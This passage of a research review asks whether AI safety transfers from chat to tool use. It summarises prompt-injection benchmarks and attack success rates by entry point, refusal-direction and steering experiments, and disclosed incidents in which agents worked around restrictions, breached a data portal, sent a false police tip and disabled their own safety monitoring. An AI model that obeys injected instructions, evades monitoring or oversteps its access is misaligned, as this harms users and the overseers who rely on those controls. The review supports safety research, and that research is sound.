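As in *Mind the GAP*, the system prompt had a large effect. Models took harmful actions in 13.64% of runs with a neutral prompt and in 2.76% with one that asked them to weigh requests carefully and refuse unethical ones. For some models, language had an even larger effect. With the ethical prompt and the same tools, Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions in 1.2% of English runs and 40.2% of Hindi runs.

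Bonás and colleagues also tested whether models could do legitimate work with the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 legitimate tasks and took no harmful action on the matching harmful requests. This shows a model can be safe with tools without avoiding them, at least on the 11 pairs of tasks in that test.

### One attack, two entry points, four sets of tools

Other experiments use indirect prompt injection instead of a harmful request. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites. They put the same malicious instruction either in a tool's output, which the agent reads after calling the tool, or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before choosing what to call. The user's task, the tools and the test for a successful attack stayed the same.

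The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for two models with opposite weaknesses and for the average of all 13.

| Model | Location of the attack | Banking | Slack | Travel | Workspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Tool output | 57.8 | 96.0 | 48.6 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tool description | 8.9 | 4.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Tool output | 5.6 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
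| Gemini 3 Flash | Tool description | 77.8 | 98.1 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| Average of 13 | Tool output | 38.7 | 58.2 | 42.8 | 10.2 |
| Average of 13 | Tool description | 36.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 14.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash would rank as far safer than GPT-4.1 in a test limited to tool outputs, and as far less safe in a test limited to descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, 35 (45%) swapped order when the attack moved. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank on one entry point barely helps predict its rank on the other.

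Testing only tool outputs understates a model's risk at the worse of the two entry points, tool outputs and descriptions, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The median is only 1.4 points, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in a tool output but failed on 18–41% of those in descriptions, depending on the suite.

The same data also allow a comparison between sets of tools, or suites, which is closer to the question of transfer between action types. Attack success rates differ greatly between suites, averaging 58% in Slack and 10% in workspace for attacks through tool outputs. The order of the models carries over much better. Based on the published rates for tool outputs, switching from one suite to another reverses the order of 9 to 22 of the 78 pairs of models, depending on the suites. Switching from tool outputs to tool descriptions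 within a suite reverses 30 to 45.

This is fairly encouraging for transfer between tools. If a model resists injected instructions better than other models when it handles bank transactions, it will probably also do so when it handles messages, as long as the attack enters the same way. But the samples are small, with only 25 Slack cases for some models, and part of the agreement comes from two models with very low rates in every suite.

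A model's weaker entry point was also fairly stable across suites. Sakib and colleagues used three suites to predict the weaker entry point in the fourth, and were right in 77% of cases. The uncertainty is wide (60–92%) because there are only 13 models.

The study also tested three defences on the banking suite, using three of the models. Repeating the user's request to the model cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, a relative reduction of 43%. It gave no protection against attacks through tool descriptions, which succeeded 51.1% of the time without the defence and 54.6% with it. Marking off untrusted text with delimiters barely helped against either type of attack. A filter that withheld tools from the model stopped every attack of both types, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

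### Which harmful actions a model takes

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful actions more directly. It tested five models as personal assistants in 120 simulated workplace scenarios. Each scenario included a malicious instruction in a web page, an email or a "skill" file (which the agent treats as operating procedure). An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

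Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login credentials or took a destructive action, but 65% of attacks aimed at other confidential data succeeded. Attempts to alter configuration files or change where the agent sent something succeeded 30–35% of the time. GPT-5.1 had no comparable hard limit. Attacks involving credentials or destruction succeeded 60–63% of the time, and it leaked data in 93% of cases.

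So whatever leads Sonnet 4.6 to protect passwords doesn't extend to confidential data in general. This is some of the best evidence that safety can be specific to an action type within one model, but it isn't conclusive, because the scenarios for different actions weren't matched. Passing on information is a normal part of an assistant's job, so a harmful request for information is easier to disguise than a harmful request to delete files.

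Attack success also depended on the entry point here. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 55% of the time through skill files, 45% through email and 20% through web pages. On Nanobot, a different framework for running the agent, email became the most effective route at 62.5%, and the overall success rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6%. With 120 scenarios, that overall increase could easily be due to chance.

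Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found large differences between kinds of harm, in tasks that used a real browser, file system and command line. Across models, unsafe behaviour was most common in tasks that could compromise computer security (72–86%) and least common in tasks that involved spreading malicious content (27.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7). Spreading malicious content is the category most like chat, because the harm is in the words. The result is consistent with safety training from chat carrying over mainly to actions that resemble chat.

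Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved worst when nobody asked for harm. It was unsafe in 85.7% of tasks where the user meant well, compared with 30% of tasks where the user was openly malicious. In one task with a well-meaning user, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key into a program's code because that was the quickest way to make the program work. Refusal training offers little protection in such tasks because there is no harmful request to refuse.

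The comparison between tools is weaker evidence because each tool came with different tasks. Agents also failed to reach the dangerous point in 35–49% of all tasks, often because they couldn't navigate a website or log in. Unsafe rates for files and code were 73.8% for o3-mini and 71.8% for GPT-4o, both within the range for browsing.

The judge model was also unreliable. In a sample of GPT-4o runs that reached the danger, human raters labelled 90% unsafe, while the judge labelled only 45% unsafe. That 45-point error is much larger than the differences of 10 or 15 points between tools.

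### Prompt injection in system cards

Developers publish their own comparisons in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model. Anthropic reports prompt-injection tests separately for coding, computer use (operating a whole computer through its screen) and browser use. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6, taken from VentureBeat's account of the system card released in February 2026.

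| Setting | Attempts allowed | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

With 200 attempts and no safeguards, the same model resisted every attack in the coding environment but failed most of the time in the graphical tests. The interface may not be the only reason for the difference. The coding environment was constrained, which may have given an attacker fewer options, and the graphical tests used extended thinking.

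The number of attempts affects the success rate nearly as much as the setting does. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed 79% of the time within eight attempts and almost always within 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others. A single-attempt figure for one setting therefore can't be compared with a 200-attempt figure for another. At 200 attempts, the safeguards reduced successful attacks by about 27%.

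Newer models do much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two of the figures. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

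Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The browser result and the Gray Swan result also come from different attacks, so they don't show that browsing is now the safer activity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 had become more resistant to direct injection, but that an agent's security against indirect injection still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

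Chat safety and agent safety don't necessarily change together from one release to the next. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at about the same rate. Someone who tested only chat would have concluded that the newer model was less safe across the board.

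### Incidents on real systems

In 2026 both companies also published cases of their agents misbehaving outside a sealed test environment. The cases involve several types of action.

Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

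An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in total, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

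It is tempting to count these cases by action type and conclude that agents are most dangerous on the web. But a rate needs a denominator:

incident rate = incidents of one type ÷ all actions of that type

Suppose a company reports ten incidents with web forms and two with payments. If its agents submitted ten million forms and made 100,000 payments, the rates are 1 per million for forms and 20 per million for payments. Payments are then 20 times as risky, even though they had fewer incidents. Calculating these rates requires the number of times agents took each action, which counts of tool downloads, such as Stein's, can't provide.

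The numerator is uncertain too, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and the company disclosed. In the invented case, if the company had caught every payment incident but only one in twenty form incidents, the two rates would be equal. Detection can also be slow. The Philadelphia police complained that it took two months to detect and report the false tip, and the Australian government learned of the June breach only in September. Incidents are probably much easier to notice in some types of action than in others, because a false tip or a mistaken payment reaches someone outside the company, while a changed setting on an internal system may not.

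These incidents show that agents take unsafe actions of several types on real systems, but not whether a safeguard that works on one type works on another. Answering that would require developers to publish how many actions of each type their agents took, with and without the safeguard, and how thoroughly they checked those actions.

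## The refusal direction in chat and in tool use

A model that refuses a request in chat but carries it out with tools may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may do so and act anyway. Two studies from autumn 2026, Rodríguez et al. and *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested these explanations by examining models' activations. Their evidence mostly supports the second. The harm is still detectable in the activations, but it is less likely to lead to a refusal. Both studies test transfer from chat to tools, not between kinds of tools.

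### Refusals fall once tools are visible

Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, harmful requests from AgentHarm. They kept the wording of each request and changed the instructions around it, which gave five conditions:

- **Chat:** no tools, and an instruction to answer in prose.
- **Agent prompt:** a system prompt that describes an autonomous assistant with tools, although there are none.
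- **Tools visible:** a list of tools, including those needed for the harmful task, but still an instruction to answer in prose.
- **Tools encouraged:** the same, except that the system prompt favours tool calls over descriptions.
- **Tool action:** the same tools and system prompt, with an instruction to carry out the request by calling them.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

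| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible | Tools encouraged | Tool action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
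| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Every model had a lower refusal rate with tools than in chat, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B refused in chat to help a drug dealer arrange a handover in Newcastle, but with tools it looked up a hotel and emailed the meeting place to three clients.

The agent prompt alone made little difference. Making tools visible produced 23–62% of the full drop, even though the models were still told to answer in prose, and encouraging tool use raised this to 35–88%. Kumar and colleagues had found that dummy tools barely changed chat refusals. The results may differ because Rodríguez and colleagues' tool list included the exact functions needed to do the harm.

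For these rates, a judge model scored the answers in the two conditions without tools, while in the three with tools the researchers checked whether the model called the harmful function. If a model wrote harmful advice without calling the function, the tool conditions may have counted it as safe, which would make the measured drop too small. To check whether one exchange was enough to judge an agent, the researchers also let the models work over several turns. Refusal rates differed by only about 6 points on average, although Llama-3.1-8B refused much more often over several turns (32% against 8%).

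### The harm signal survives the change

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether the models still represented the harm by computing two harm directions for each model, one from chat prompts and one from tool prompts. They used the activations just before the model starts to write. A prompt's harm reading is how far its activations lie along a harm direction.

The chat direction separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913, depending on the model, compared with 0.811 to 0.947 on chat prompts. The tool direction also separated harmful from harmless chat prompts, with an AUROC of 0.732 to 0.941.

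But the two directions are far from identical. Their cosine similarity was 0.22 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Noise alone doesn't explain the difference, because two estimates from separate halves of the requests in the same setting had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.99.

It may seem odd that a direction with a cosine of 0.22 can still detect harm. The reason is that AUROC depends on the gap between harmful and harmless readings relative to their spread. If both groups of readings follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, then

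AUROC = Φ(gap ÷ (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose harmful tool prompts differ from harmless ones by 10 units along the tool direction. A chat direction at a cosine of 0.22 picks up a gap of 2.2. If readings along it have a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC is Φ(0.78), or about 0.78. The chat direction misses most of the difference, but what it picks up is enough to rank most pairs of prompts correctly.

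Shared wording may explain part of this transfer. The harmful request has the same words in both settings, so a direction that responds to suspicious wording would carry over just as well as one that responds to harm.

Rodríguez and colleagues also ablated neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. Ablation means removing part of a model's computation to see what changes. For each setting, they selected the neurons that contributed more to the harm reading there than in the other setting, and replaced each neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests.

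In the seven models with a standard architecture, ablating the chat neurons reduced the harm reading in chat more than ablating the tool neurons did, and the reverse was true in tool use. Ablating either set also had a larger effect than ablating comparable random neurons. The models therefore seem to use partly different neurons to compute harm in chat and in tool use. The split was not consistent for attention heads, which move information between words, or for gpt-oss-20b, which routes each word through only some of its neurons.

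### A higher bar for refusing

If the harm is still readable, the models must be responding to it differently in chat than with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues compared prompts with similar harm readings and found that models were more likely to refuse in chat.

A model's refusal threshold is the harmfulness reading at which it refuses half the time. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold was below the reading of every harmful request tested, so these models usually refused even mild ones. The tool threshold was higher than the chat threshold in every model and fell within the range of readings for harmful requests. Refusal rates differed most for the third of requests with the lowest readings, where they were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. Refusals with tools were also easier to disrupt by changing either the activations or the prompt.

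A low threshold also leads models to refuse harmless requests. In the chat condition, they refused 23–61% of these requests, according to the paper's breakdown of their answers. This range excludes answers that only said the model lacked the necessary tools, although some of the remaining refusals mentioned that as well. Some of the drop in refusals from chat to tool use may therefore be a reduction in excessive caution.

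Tools also lowered the harm readings. In the seven standard models, 81–100% of requests had a lower reading with tools than in chat. This drop doesn't show that tools weaken the harm signal in particular, because adding tools moves the activations in many directions at once, and the shift along the harm direction is not unusually large. Rodríguez and colleagues measured the same shift along 400 random directions, and the harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles.

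The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on privacy. Rodríguez and colleagues wrote 250 scenarios in which sending a message was acceptable if it contained a work update but not if it disclosed someone's private information. The system prompt stated this rule and was the same with and without tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the improper requests in chat and 0.4% with tools, while Qwen3-8B refused 86.4% in chat and none with tools. The drop was only 8 to 11 percentage points for the Gemma models, and too small to distinguish from chance for gpt-oss-20b. So stating a limit in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model will follow it when it acts, although agents in Ying and colleagues' tests usually followed such limits.

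### Requests refused in chat, then carried out

Average refusal rates don't show whether a model acts on the same requests that it refused in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* measures this with conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

A score of 0 means that every chat refusal carried over. The score covers only requests the model refused in chat, so unlike the GAP rate in *Mind the GAP*, it can't fall simply because the model refuses less in chat.

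The study used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, ordinary tool use, and tool use with added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. The study used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as requests for protected health information. The rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs.

The next table shows results for ordinary tool use, with 384 harmful requests per model. I calculated the last column from the paper's other figures.

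| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, but made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of the requests it had refused. Its chat refusals predicted little about its tool use, since unsafe calls were nearly as common on requests it had refused (52%) as on the others (62%). In Llama, unsafe calls were about half as common on refused requests as on the others. Chat refusals therefore predict tool use to some extent, and better in some models than in others.

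Command-R-7B's low score is misleading because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Across the five models, 73–100% of the calls made on harmful requests were unsafe.

Pressure in the prompt raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but not in the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt had a larger effect. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, though it was still 39% in Qwen with the reminders.

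### Restoring the missing signal

The same study then tested whether a weaker refusal signal causes the unsafe calls. It derived its refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless chat requests, so the direction corresponds to what Rodríguez and colleagues call the harm direction. Readings along this direction fell when the models had tools, except in Llama. In all five models, a lower reading predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

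Prediction doesn't establish cause, so the researchers used activation patching, which copies a value from one run of a model into another. They ran each request in chat and recorded the reading a along the direction r̂. They then ran the version with tools and replaced its reading with the one from chat:

x′ = x + (a_chat − a_tool) r̂

If the reading is 5 in chat and 2 with tools, patching adds 3 units along r̂ and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. If the lower reading causes the unsafe call, this should restore the refusal.

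| Model | Cosine between chat and tool directions | Unsafe calls that patching stopped | Stopped because the model made a safe call instead | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 24% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 20% | 6% | 93% |
| Command-R-7B | 0.39 | 34% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 90% | 3% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.21 | 13% | 3% | 96% |

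Patching stopped between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly by causing the model to make no call. It turned only 3–9% of the unsafe calls into safe ones. Gemma's 90% is based on about 39 unsafe calls, and in nearly all of these cases the patched model made no call. Strong steering along the same direction also removed most of Gemma's harmless calls, so patching may have made Gemma less likely to use tools in general.

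I would not conclude from this that refusal directions matter little for tool use, because the study may have chosen poor ones.

Arditi and colleagues accept a refusal direction only if removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless requests. Only Command-R's direction passed this test. Each model's direction came from the layer where harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, but in Qwen and Llama, directions from other layers passed.

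Ablating the direction also had inconsistent effects. In chat, it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 33% in Command-R and from 49% to 33% in Mistral, much as Arditi and colleagues would predict. In Qwen, it raised refusals from 78% to 94%. Because this is the opposite of the expected effect, ablating the direction in Qwen can't fairly test whether chat refusal controls tool use.

The fall in readings is also hard to interpret. *Behavior Beyond Text* tests whether the fall differs from zero, but Rodríguez and colleagues found that readings along random directions can shift just as much when tools appear.

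### What steering costs

Patching needs a matching chat run, so it is useful for research but impractical as a defence. A developer could instead steer the model by adding a fixed amount of the refusal direction to every run, but this has drawbacks, as the results for Qwen3-14B show.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests with an unsafe call | Harmless requests with a tool call | Garbled outputs |
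| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 54% | 66% | 0% |
| 200 | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| 450 | 24% | 48% | 2% |
| 700 | 3% | 22% | 51% |

Steering at a strength of 450 reduces unsafe calls from 0.54 to 0.24 per harmful request (56%) and tool use on harmless requests from 0.66 to 0.48 (27%). Because most requests to a real agent are harmless, this setting can prevent many more useful calls than unsafe ones. If 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, for example, it prevents about 3 unsafe calls and about 178 useful ones.

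Weaker steering gives a better trade-off between preventing unsafe calls and keeping harmless ones. At a strength of 200, steering removed 28% of Qwen's unsafe calls and 5% of its harmless ones. In Mistral, weak steering cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. No setting removed nearly all unsafe calls without also removing most of the harmless ones or garbling the output.

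*PatchBench* (2026) similarly reports that steering on every prompt produces many refusals but noticeably worsens answers to harmless requests. As a remedy, *Behavior Beyond Text* suggests steering only when an unsafe call seems likely. Another possible problem is that the refusal direction overlaps with whatever controls tool use in general, since *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) found a single direction that raises or lowers the rate of tool calls.

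### Where the two studies disagree

In both studies, Llama's chat and tool directions were close to perpendicular. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports a cosine of 0.21 between them, an angle of about 78 degrees, and Rodríguez and colleagues found cosines of 0.22 and 0.26 in the two Llama models they tested. The small overlap may explain why patching had so little effect in Llama. Patching restored a reading that had hardly fallen, along a direction only weakly related to harm in tool prompts.

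The Llama results warrant some caution, however, because the model's baseline varied between experiments. Without any intervention, it made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main experiment of *Behavior Beyond Text*, but on 45–61% in the experiments on patching, ablation and steering.

The studies report different results for other models. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, *Behavior Beyond Text* found cosines of 0.74 to 0.80 and concluded that tools weaken a shared signal instead of rotating it. Rodríguez and colleagues found cosines of only 0.22 and 0.25 for two newer Gemma models. The choice of layer could explain some of this difference, because Rodríguez and colleagues measured at the deepest layer they examined and found that the directions generally move apart with depth. The cosines also vary with the type of request. On the privacy scenarios, they rose to 0.65 and 0.67 for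 the same Gemma models but fell for the Qwen models.

The angle between the directions doesn't predict how much safety a model loses. Across the eight models Rodríguez and colleagues tested, the correlation between the cosine of the angle and the relative drop in refusals is about −0.05. Gemma-4-12B had one of the lowest cosines (0.25) and the smallest drop, while Qwen3-32B had one of the highest (0.61) and the second-largest drop. Developers therefore can't measure this angle instead of testing what a model does with tools.

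### Recognising harm without acting on it

Even in chat, recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each. Steering along the harm direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model judged the request harmful. Some jailbreaks worked by weakening the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

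This seems to conflict with the two tool studies, which both found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned. The results probably differ because the studies took their measurements at different points in the text. According to *HARC* (2026), earlier work measured harm at the instruction and refusal at the text that follows it. The tool studies measured both just before the model's first word, by which point the two signals may have merged.

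The gap also varies by subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), chat models that recognised a harm still gave guidance in 4% of cases involving trafficking and 79% of those involving surveillance.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the gap directly in agents. The study gave three open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, workplace scenarios in which a stated policy forbade an action that the model could still take. In one version, the model judged whether to allow or block the action. In the other, it chose its next tool call. No calls were executed, so a model counted as preferring the forbidden call if it gave that call a higher score than the alternatives. Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of 60 scenarios, Mistral-Small in 35, and Gemma-3-27B in all 60.

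The models encoded information about whether an action was permitted when they chose what to do. A probe trained only on the judgement version could tell permitted from forbidden actions in the tool version, with a best AUROC of 0.756 to 0.875. Chen and colleagues also found a direction that reliably pushed each model's verdict towards "block", but its effect on the choice of action was only 1.0–3.6% of the effect of a direction fitted to that choice.

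Written verdicts worked much better. Putting the word "block" in the prompt strongly shifted all three models' preferences. Agents may benefit more from reading a verdict, perhaps one written by a guard model, than from an intervention that sharpens their internal judgement. This fits the *SEAM* result that one sentence describing a hazard prevented most harmful actions by general-purpose models.

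### Training refusals in plain text

Steering and patching change one direction, whereas safety training can change the whole model. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested both on the decision to call a tool. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests asked the model to read a relevant page and use it for a task such as explaining how to make a drug.

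In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. This is less alarming than it would be if the tool made payments, because fetching a page does little harm by itself. The answer that follows matters more, and on average 74.5% of the answers after a harmful request and a tool call were harmful. Mistral-7B rarely used the tool, but 64.5% of its answers without it were still harmful.

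Nawal and colleagues replaced parts of the requests with neutral wording to see what the models were responding to. Replacing the requested operation, such as "explain how to produce", changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. The models were therefore responding to the operation as well as the topic, although the replacements also changed how natural and specific the requests sounded.

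Nawal and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from chat without tools and steered the models along it. After they subtracted the effect of a random direction, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but rose by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The test was uninformative for the other three models, either because random steering had already pushed them to an extreme or because they hardly called the tool to begin with. The strength of steering also differed between models, so the sizes of these changes aren't directly comparable. The rise in Qwen2.5-7B shows that steering along a direction associated with refusal in chat can make harmful calls more common.

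The training experiment is more encouraging. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved tools. Harmful tool calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Relative to the rates in the main experiment, these are reductions of about 68%, 65% and 28%. The three models still called the tool on 94.9–99.0% of harmless requests.

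This is direct evidence that refusal training in chat can carry over to a tool that never appeared in the training. But the training worked cleanly in only three of the seven models. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Llama-3.2-3B lost about a fifth of its harmless calls. Each model had only one training run, so some of these failures might disappear with different settings. The harmless requests only asked for a summary of the page, so a model that had become too cautious about sensitive topics could still have passed.

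### What else changes along with the tools

None of these experiments changes only the model's access to tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the chat prompts don't mention tools but the versions with tools name them, so some of the conditioned divergence may come from the wording. Rodríguez and colleagues control for this better because they kept the request the same and tested the agent prompt without tools. But their tool-action condition also adds an instruction to act, which accounts for much of the drop in several models.

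The models are also small to mid-sized, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, because this work requires access to a model's activations. Nawal and colleagues repeated their behavioural tests on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which called the tool on 21–44% of harmful requests and 93–99% of harmless ones. But only the developers can check whether the harm and refusal directions in these models behave the same way.

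Reasoning could matter even more, because many current agents reason at length before they act, while Rodríguez and colleagues switched it off where they could and *Behavior Beyond Text* ran its models without it. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in a small DeepSeek model, so the steering results may not hold for agents that reason. Reasoning may also give a model another chance to connect the harm it has recognised with the action it is about to take. In *SEAM*, reasoning reduced harmful actions on screen but did not eliminate them.

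## Steering directions applied to tools they were not fitted on

A steering direction fitted on a few tools can control whether a model calls many others, including email and database tools. However, the direction affects the model's general tendency to call tools, so using it to suppress calls can stop a legitimate payment as easily as a fraudulent one. Studies that steer specifically against unsafe calls have tested transfer between languages, model sizes and threats, but not between action types.

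### One direction for calling any tool

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, from August 2026, fitted a direction on web search, calculator and Python tools, using a procedure that does not involve safety. The researchers ranked a few thousand ordinary questions by how likely the model was to open its answer with a tool call. The direction is the model's mean representation of the questions most likely to prompt a call minus its mean representation of those least likely to. Adding it encourages tool calls and subtracting it suppresses them.

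They tried the direction on six held-out tools and compared it with a separate direction fitted to each tool, scaled to the same length. The table shows how much each direction lowered the natural-log probability of starting a tool call on harmless requests. A drop of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Held-out tool | Three-tool direction | Tool's own direction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
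| Translation | 25.3 | 18.4 | 1.38 |
| Weather | 20.1 | 18.8 | 1.07 |
| Unit conversion | 26.8 | 23.1 | 1.16 |
| Email | 22.4 | 16.7 | 1.34 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 20.2 | 22.9 | 0.88 |
| Stock prices | 23.9 | 16.6 | 1.44 |

The three-tool direction had a larger effect than the tool's own direction on five of the six tools. This may be because the three-tool direction came from thousands of varied questions, while each tool's own direction came from a few hundred. The weather direction, for example, may partly encode the difference between weather and other topics.

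The extra strength has little practical value, because a drop of 16.7 would already nearly rule out a call at the start of the answer. A drop of 22.4 divides the probability of an email call by about five billion. The study didn't report how often the model actually called these six tools. For the original three, the same steering strength cut the call rate to zero in all five models tested.

The direction hardly affects which tool a model chooses. With the direction added, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 82% of questions, up from 7%. All the calls on factual questions still went to the search tool, 99% of calls on arithmetic went to the calculator, and 90% of calls on text and date puzzles went to Python.

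Removing the direction, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, is different from subtracting it. In Gemma-4-E4B, removing the direction *raised* the call rate from 37% to 90%. The model's average reading along the direction was below zero, so setting that reading to zero pushed the model towards calling.

### New tasks and longer conversations

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction from a much narrower contrast in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Qwen3-8B called a tool in response to the first version and answered in text in response to the second. The direction was the average difference in activations between the two versions over 300 pairs.

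The researchers then applied the direction to web searches, database queries and emails, with 100 pairs of requests for each. Subtracting it stopped every call, and adding it triggered a call on every request that the model would otherwise have answered in text. The direction worked without refitting, but the researchers had partly refitted its strength by using examples from each new domain to adjust the vector's length.

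A harder test, run without this adjustment, used long customer-service conversations about telecoms with 16 to 43 tools available. Subtracting the direction stopped only 36.7% of calls, and adding it triggered calls at 70% of the points where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the direction had a real effect, though a much weaker one than in short prompts. Success rates in the new domains also varied by model, at 88–100% in six models and 43% in Granite-3.3-8B.

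Gong and colleagues also found that much of the tendency to call tools comes from the instructions around a request. With neutral wording, the average probability of a call was 85%. Deleting the prompt's explanation of the tool-call format reduced this to almost nothing. This may help explain why refusals fell in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiments as soon as tools were visible, since the prompt already made a call more likely.

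### Directions for particular tools

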